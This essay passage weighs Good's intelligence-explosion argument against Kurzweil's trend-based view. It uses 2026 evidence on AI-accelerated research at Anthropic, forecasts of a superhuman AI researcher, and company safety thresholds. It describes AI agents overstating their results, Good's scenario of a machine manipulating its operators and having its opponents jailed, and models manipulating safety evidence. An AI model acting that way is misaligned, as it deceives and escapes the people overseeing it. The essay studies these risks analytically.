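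Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information, so the public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can still examine the benchmark results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. That last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

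A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger gain in the speed of research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing for training. If software used to supply half the progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
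2. Software progress depends on labour and on computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, the labour has to go four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is similar to Yudkowsky's 2008 thought experiment, in which engineers ran on their own chips.

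Tadepalli doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, a 2.5-fold gain in software progress takes about 5.3 times as much labour if computing for experiments stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times as much if computing also rises 2.5-fold above that path. Allowing for such purchases, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 percent.

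A useful AI can also create feedback by bringing in money to buy more chips. This feedback depends on customers, investors and chip factories, so it can't go faster than they do. It resembles the growing investment in Kurzweil's equations more than a machine that redesigns itself.

Buying chips rapidly would also hide a shortage of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at the time. The critics' objection applies when AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips, which hadn't yet happened at Anthropic.

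A doubled rate also does not show that r is above 1. Davidson and his co-authors point out that handing research over to AI speeds up progress at first, whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, progress then slows again.

### Forecasts for 2027 and after

METR's findings led some forecasters to expect the feedback loop to close very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 percent.

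They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several methods lead to similar dates:

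| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing what research to do | July to September 2027 |
| Extension of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |

The last three methods extend a trend and leave out further feedback from automation. They use Kurzweil's kind of reasoning to date the start of Good's explosion. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had likewise preferred to forecast automated coding from the speed-up that AI gives software engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They subtract 1 from the speed-up, because a value of 1 means no help, and estimate how often the remainder doubles. Going from a speed-up of 1.5 to one of 3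 therefore takes two doublings, because the remainder rises from 0.5 to 2.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because all of them use recent data from the same few companies, and METR's report was the biggest reason for the change in the forecast. The earliest date also depends on a generous estimate of AI's judgment. In the typical run behind that date, AI in September 2026 is as good as a median researcher at choosing what to work on. This is hard to reconcile with the results Kirgis and colleagues got when they tested agents a few months earlier, although those agents used older models.

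The wait could be much longer if AI research needs far more experiments than AI companies can currently run, or if the last tasks to automate turn out to be the hardest.

The tasks hardest to automate would limit the speed of research, because people would still have to do them. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and left the rest to people, research would go ten times as fast, and more AI would not make it any faster. To track how much is left, Epoch AI divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. An average rating would be misleading, since one important task that stayed near zero could delay all the others.

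### Telling a closed loop from a steady trend

Better tools and a self-accelerating loop both speed up progress at first, but they differ in later doublings. Suppose AI takes over all software research and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With r at 1.2 and λ at 1, the next three take 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months. With r at 0.8, they take 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months. Ordinary noise in benchmark scores could easily hide the difference at the second doubling, but by the fourth, progress would be more than twice as fast with the higher r.

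Before full automation, it is useful to compare how much AI speeds up researchers with how fast the models improve. If researchers' speed-up rises from tenfold to thirtyfold over 2027 but models keep improving at twice the old rate, harder problems or scarce computing are offsetting the extra labour, which would favour a steady trend. If models start improving at three or four times the old rate without an unusual rise in computing, the feedback is getting stronger.

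A slowdown in spending would be an even better test. If companies expanded their data centres more slowly and software efficiency still doubled in less and less time, Good's loop would be the most likely explanation. If progress slowed along with spending, money had been driving much of the earlier acceleration. Developers with few chips offer a similar comparison now. If one of them keeps up with richer competitors by using AI researchers heavily, the shortage of experiments matters less than critics think.

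Repeating the tests of whole research projects would show whether AI can improve AI without people. Every new unpublished paper provides a question whose answer no model has seen, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models. If agents regularly produced work the original authors would accept, and reported honestly what failed, that would remove the clearest sign that people are still indispensable. If agents kept failing while their benchmark scores climbed, AI would look more like a very powerful tool for human researchers, and the evidence would fit Kurzweil's picture, in which tools help people build better tools, more closely than Good's.

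## What each argument implies about danger and control

AI agents that overstate their results are a nuisance while people still check the work, but in a research loop without people, such a fault could pass into every later generation of machines. Good saw the general problem and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Kurzweil left those words out when he quoted the sentence. He expects people to pass on their values by merging with their machines.

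### Good's proviso

Good's proviso requires less than full control. People would not have to know how to control a machine smarter than themselves, because the machine would tell them. It would only have to be cooperative enough to give honest advice, though people would have to recognise that the advice was good.

Both conditions are hard to meet. A machine with aims of its own has a reason to recommend controls it can escape, so people need some control over it before they ask for its advice. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and many people can follow a proof they could not have discovered. But a flaw in a method of control might not show until the method failed, and the machine that proposed it would understand the flaw best.

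Later machines make control harder. In the abstract of the 1965 paper, Good expects ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors and declines to guess what principles they will use. Any control people have over the first machine would have to carry over to machines that people neither designed nor understand.

In 1959, Good wrote that the intelligence explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. That aim leaves open whom to serve when people disagree, and whether to give people what they ask for or what would be good for them.

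Good nevertheless wanted the machine soon because, as he wrote in his 1965 paper, human survival depended on building it early. Barrat links this urgency to the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and to Good's memory of how computing machines had helped against Germany. In 1962, Good also predicted that the machines would cause overpopulation by helping to eliminate disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots, though he hoped they would suggest remedies too. But the sooner people build the machine, the less time they have to make it safe and docile.

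By 1970, Good had described how people might lose control of a machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes his reply to people who wanted to rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and suggest paying them well. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians. He called for an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

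In 1982, Good extended to ethics the idea behind his proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Philosophers had not settled the main ethical questions in 2,500 years, so one option was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve them. This has the same difficulty as the proviso, because the machine would need acceptable aims before anyone could trust its answer about which aims are acceptable.

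Late in life, Good came to doubt the opening sentence of his paper. In 1998, at 82, he wrote a third-person biographical note for an IEEE Computer Society award. According to Barrat, who got a copy from Good's assistant Leslie Pendleton, he wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

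The evidence for this change of mind is thin but credible. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, its tone is playful, and Barrat was writing a book about the dangers of AI. But even before she found the note, Pendleton remembered that Good had changed his mind, and the worry fits what he wrote in 1970. By 1998, he seems to have lost confidence mainly in people, whom he no longer expected to prepare in time.

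### Kurzweil's merger and the nearer dangers

In 2005, Kurzweil wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". This is partly a definition, since he counts any intelligence that comes out of human civilisation as human, and it gives no reason to expect the machines to treat people well. It is also a forecast that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect neurons to computers, so that AI develops inside people as well as around them. The forecast does bear on safety, because people who think with a machine's help would have some influence over what it does.

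That influence might not last. Kurzweil expects the power of the machine part of a person's thinking to at least double every year, while the biological part stays about the same. If the two start out equal, the biological part is about 0.1 percent of the total after ten years. He accepts this, and writes that the merged stage will eventually give way to a "postbiological" era in which "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential". On his account, merging lets people pass on their values but doesn't keep biological people in charge.

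Kurzweil's timetable also leaves a gap, because he expects human-level AI in 2029 and connections between brains and computers in the 2030s. For some years, very capable machines would exist outside people, and their makers would have to control them without those connections.

Kurzweil expects some people to refuse to merge with machines. He writes that superhuman intelligences will seem to them like devoted servants, and that serving them will take only a trivial part of the machines' power. In one of the book's imaginary conversations, Kurzweil's character expects the machines to respect their biological heritage, and a machine from 2048 promises reverence. Molly, the woman from 2004, complains that this would make her a "revered pet".

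Kurzweil's chapter on risk covers genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, by which he mainly means AI beyond the human level. He starts with genetics because that danger already existed. Since the 1980s, he writes, an ordinary college laboratory had been able to make pathogens that might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He then turns to self-replicating nanobots, which are robots built on the scale of molecules. He estimates that a nanobot would have to make about 10^39 copies of itself to consume all the carbon in living things. That takes 130 doublings, or about three and a half hours at 100 seconds each. Because nanobots travel slowly, he thinks the destruction would actually take weeks, but it could take only about 90 minutes if they had first spread unnoticed around the world.

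Kurzweil expects each dangerous technology to be countered by the next one. He expects nanobots to defeat engineered viruses in the 2020s, and advanced AI to defeat hostile nanobots later on. His sequence has no later technology to counter unfriendly AI, which he calls "an even more compelling existential risk" than nanobots, although the dangers from biotechnology and nanotechnology come sooner.

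Kurzweil writes that people can try to manage nanotechnology, but that "superintelligence innately cannot be controlled". One safeguard for nanobots, the "broadcast architecture", would require each one to get its copying instructions from a secure central server. This would work only because nanobots are not clever enough to get around it. Kurzweil also discusses Yudkowsky's proposals for "friendly AI", which would require a first design with no unrecoverable mistakes. He finds the proposals useful for discussion, but thinks nobody can yet guarantee that AI will have human values.

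To guard against dangerous AI, Kurzweil wants many groups to develop it in small steps in an open market, where customers can reject each version. He also wants society to practise the values it hopes AI will absorb, such as liberty and tolerance. He argues that secret government programmes would be less stable, and that a ban on whole fields would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground. But he accepts narrower limits, including temporary moratoriums like the one on gene splicing in the 1970s. He acknowledges that his strategy for AI is vague and "certainly not foolproof".

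The market is a safeguard against faults that customers can see, but it is much less effective against faults that a machine hides or that harm people other than the buyer. Kurzweil's best evidence is the record of computer viruses, which programmers had contained with little regulation. But those viruses were not intelligent, and he argues elsewhere in the same chapter that a greater intelligence will always find a way around the defences of a lesser one. The record is therefore weak evidence about AI.

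Kurzweil has since kept much the same position. In 2023, he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought its wording was too vague, and that anyone who paused could fall behind those who didn't. His 2024 book discusses AI in a chapter on peril, alongside nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology. It describes technical research on making AI follow human intentions, and he remains cautiously optimistic.

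### Time to correct mistakes and rivals to check them

Kurzweil's defences depend on small steps and many participants. Customers can reject a bad version only if they have time to see what it does before the next one arrives. A long fall in the price of computing tends to provide both. It leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity in his forecast, and lets more people afford the same computing power.

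Good allowed for a much smaller gap. In a passage Barrat quotes, he thought it "fairly probable" that people who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could also build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Suppose people need six months to find and repair a dangerous fault. If machines double in ability every 12 months, they improve by about 41 percent during the repair. Now suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the previous one. If the fault appears after the second redesign, in month 18, all the remaining redesigns happen during the six-month repair. Manufacturing and testing would slow the redesigns in practice, but people could still end up repairing a machine that was several generations out of date.

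A fast loop also makes it harder for rivals to check each other. Take two developers on identical growth curves, one of them three months behind. If ability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always 2^(3/12), or 1.19, times as capable as the follower. If ability instead follows the hyperbolic curve W = K/(T − t), where K is a constant, t is time in months and T is the month when the formula reaches infinity, the leader's advantage is

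1 + 3/(T − t).

| Time until the leader's formula reaches infinity | Leader's advantage, exponential growth | Leader's advantage, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.19 times | 1.13 times |
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 1 week | 1.19 times | 14 times |

The follower is three months behind the leader in every row. It can remain a serious competitor indefinitely on the exponential curve, but on the hyperbolic curve the same delay eventually leaves it far behind. Nobody may then be able to control the leader or the leader's machine.

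### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

That calculation assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in a long debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could improve itself quickly enough to outgrow everyone else. Hanson expected growth to be spread across a whole economy of machines and firms.

Hanson argued that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, which spread through trade, imitation and people changing jobs. A city or company that tried to invent everything it needed would fall behind those that traded. Farming and industry both made the world economy grow much faster, and neither left a single group in control of it. To take control, a lone machine would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

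Yudkowsky replied that intelligence differs from other products. Fairly small changes to our ancestors' brains gave humans an enormous advantage over other apes, who could not trade for a share of it. An AI that rewrites its own program does not need suppliers for each improvement, and developers with different designs may be unable to swap parts of their machines' minds. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, a short lead could grow into a decisive one.

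Developments since then support parts of both positions. Nobody has built a leading AI system in a basement, because training one takes data centres that cost billions. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index in November 2026 came from different companies, which suggests that ideas spread or that rivals find them independently. This is close to what Hanson expected. But companies also use their models to speed up their own research. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is the kind of local feedback Yudkowsky had in mind. The debate remains open because no company has yet automated the whole research loop.

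### Gradual loss of control and shared explosions

A slow rise in machine intelligence can also end badly. Good's 1970 story about the power switch could unfold slowly. Each early step looks like sensible advice, and the operators could take years to retire. In the same timeline, lukeprog quotes a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. Cade argued that a government must either restrict what its machine may know and get worse advice, or in effect give the machine control of the country. Any nation that accepts a machine's rule gains an advantage, so the others must follow or be dominated. Cade expected the process to end in a single authority over the whole Earth.

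In Kurzweil's account, the many people involved may have time to respond to the danger, but competition gives each of them a reason not to use it. They could all see the problem coming and still hand over more decisions to machines every year.

A fast rise in machine intelligence can also be widely shared. Good's argument does not limit the number of machines, and in 1959 he expected a great many excellent ones to follow soon after the first very good one. A developer could release its software to everyone, and improvements could spread within days. The machines could check one another even if people could no longer keep up.

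Having several machines that can restrain one another helps more when the machines differ. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10 percent chance of a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten machines have one is one in ten billion, so at least one safe machine will almost certainly be available to restrain the others. If the machines are copies of one program, they share any fault, and the chance that all ten are dangerous is 10 percent.

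Spreading power widely protects people from a single ruler but also gives more of them the means to cause a catastrophe. With ten independent designs, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises to 65 percent. A dangerous machine is tolerable if the others can contain it, but not if it, or one person using it, can do irreparable harm. Kurzweil's own examples, viruses and nanobots, can do that kind of harm.

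Kurzweil's nanobot example also shows that a runaway process doesn't need Good's feedback. The nanobots' doubling time is constant, so their growth is only exponential, but they double every 100 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to respond. The danger depends on how fast a process runs compared with how fast people can correct it, and the shape of the growth curve is only one of the things that can change the process's speed.

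### Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

AI companies now publish frameworks that call for stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Several treat AI that does AI research as a separate danger, which is Good's concern.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the reason directly. Automated AI research could speed up AI so much that all the other threats the policy lists, such as help with biological weapons, develop very quickly. Either of two findings would put a model over the threshold:

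1. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
2. AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one year. If a normal year makes training 9 times as effective, counting gains in both computing and algorithms, a doubled year makes it 81 times as effective. Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The test therefore uses a long-run trend, the kind of evidence Kurzweil uses, to detect the start of the feedback loop Good described.

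METR's estimate for October 2026 is close to this threshold, though Tadepalli doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Under the policy, a substantial contribution from AI only has to be plausible, so Anthropic could reach the threshold before anyone has determined how much AI contributed.

Above the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including bad behaviour by employees or the AI systems themselves. It also recommends that every leading developer show that nobody inside the company, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. It warns that AI may by then be doing much of the research behind safety assessments, so people should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. This is a practical form of the problem in Good's proviso, since people would depend on advice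 from the machines they were trying to control.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, alongside biological and chemical threats and cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The Critical rule suits a self-improvement loop, which could run entirely inside a company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes Astra as the first model to be rated Critical, for cybersecurity, so no earlier model had received that rating for self-improvement.

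The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement comes too late. One test for the threshold requires progress to run at five times the normal speed for several months. Seven months at that speed would produce about three years of progress, compared with 14 months at Anthropic's twofold rate. The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement precisely, and that no outside evaluators assessed GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. It proposes that an independent body call a halt once AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months.

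The timing objection is strong if the loop is fast, because a test that needs months of accelerated progress might finish too late for people to respond. If progress speeds up only gradually, a twofold threshold could trigger expensive safeguards long before any runaway. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also included levels for AI that speeds up or automates machine-learning research from its first version in 2024.

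Thresholds also work only if companies act on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that competitors are doing the same. The reasoning resembles Good's fear in 1998 that competition between nations would keep people from stopping.

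OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, much as Kurzweil did in 2005. But OpenAI also wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Kurzweil saw no need for such a limit because he expected people to keep up by merging with the machines. Competition makes the limit hard to maintain, because a developer that respects it could lose to one that does not.
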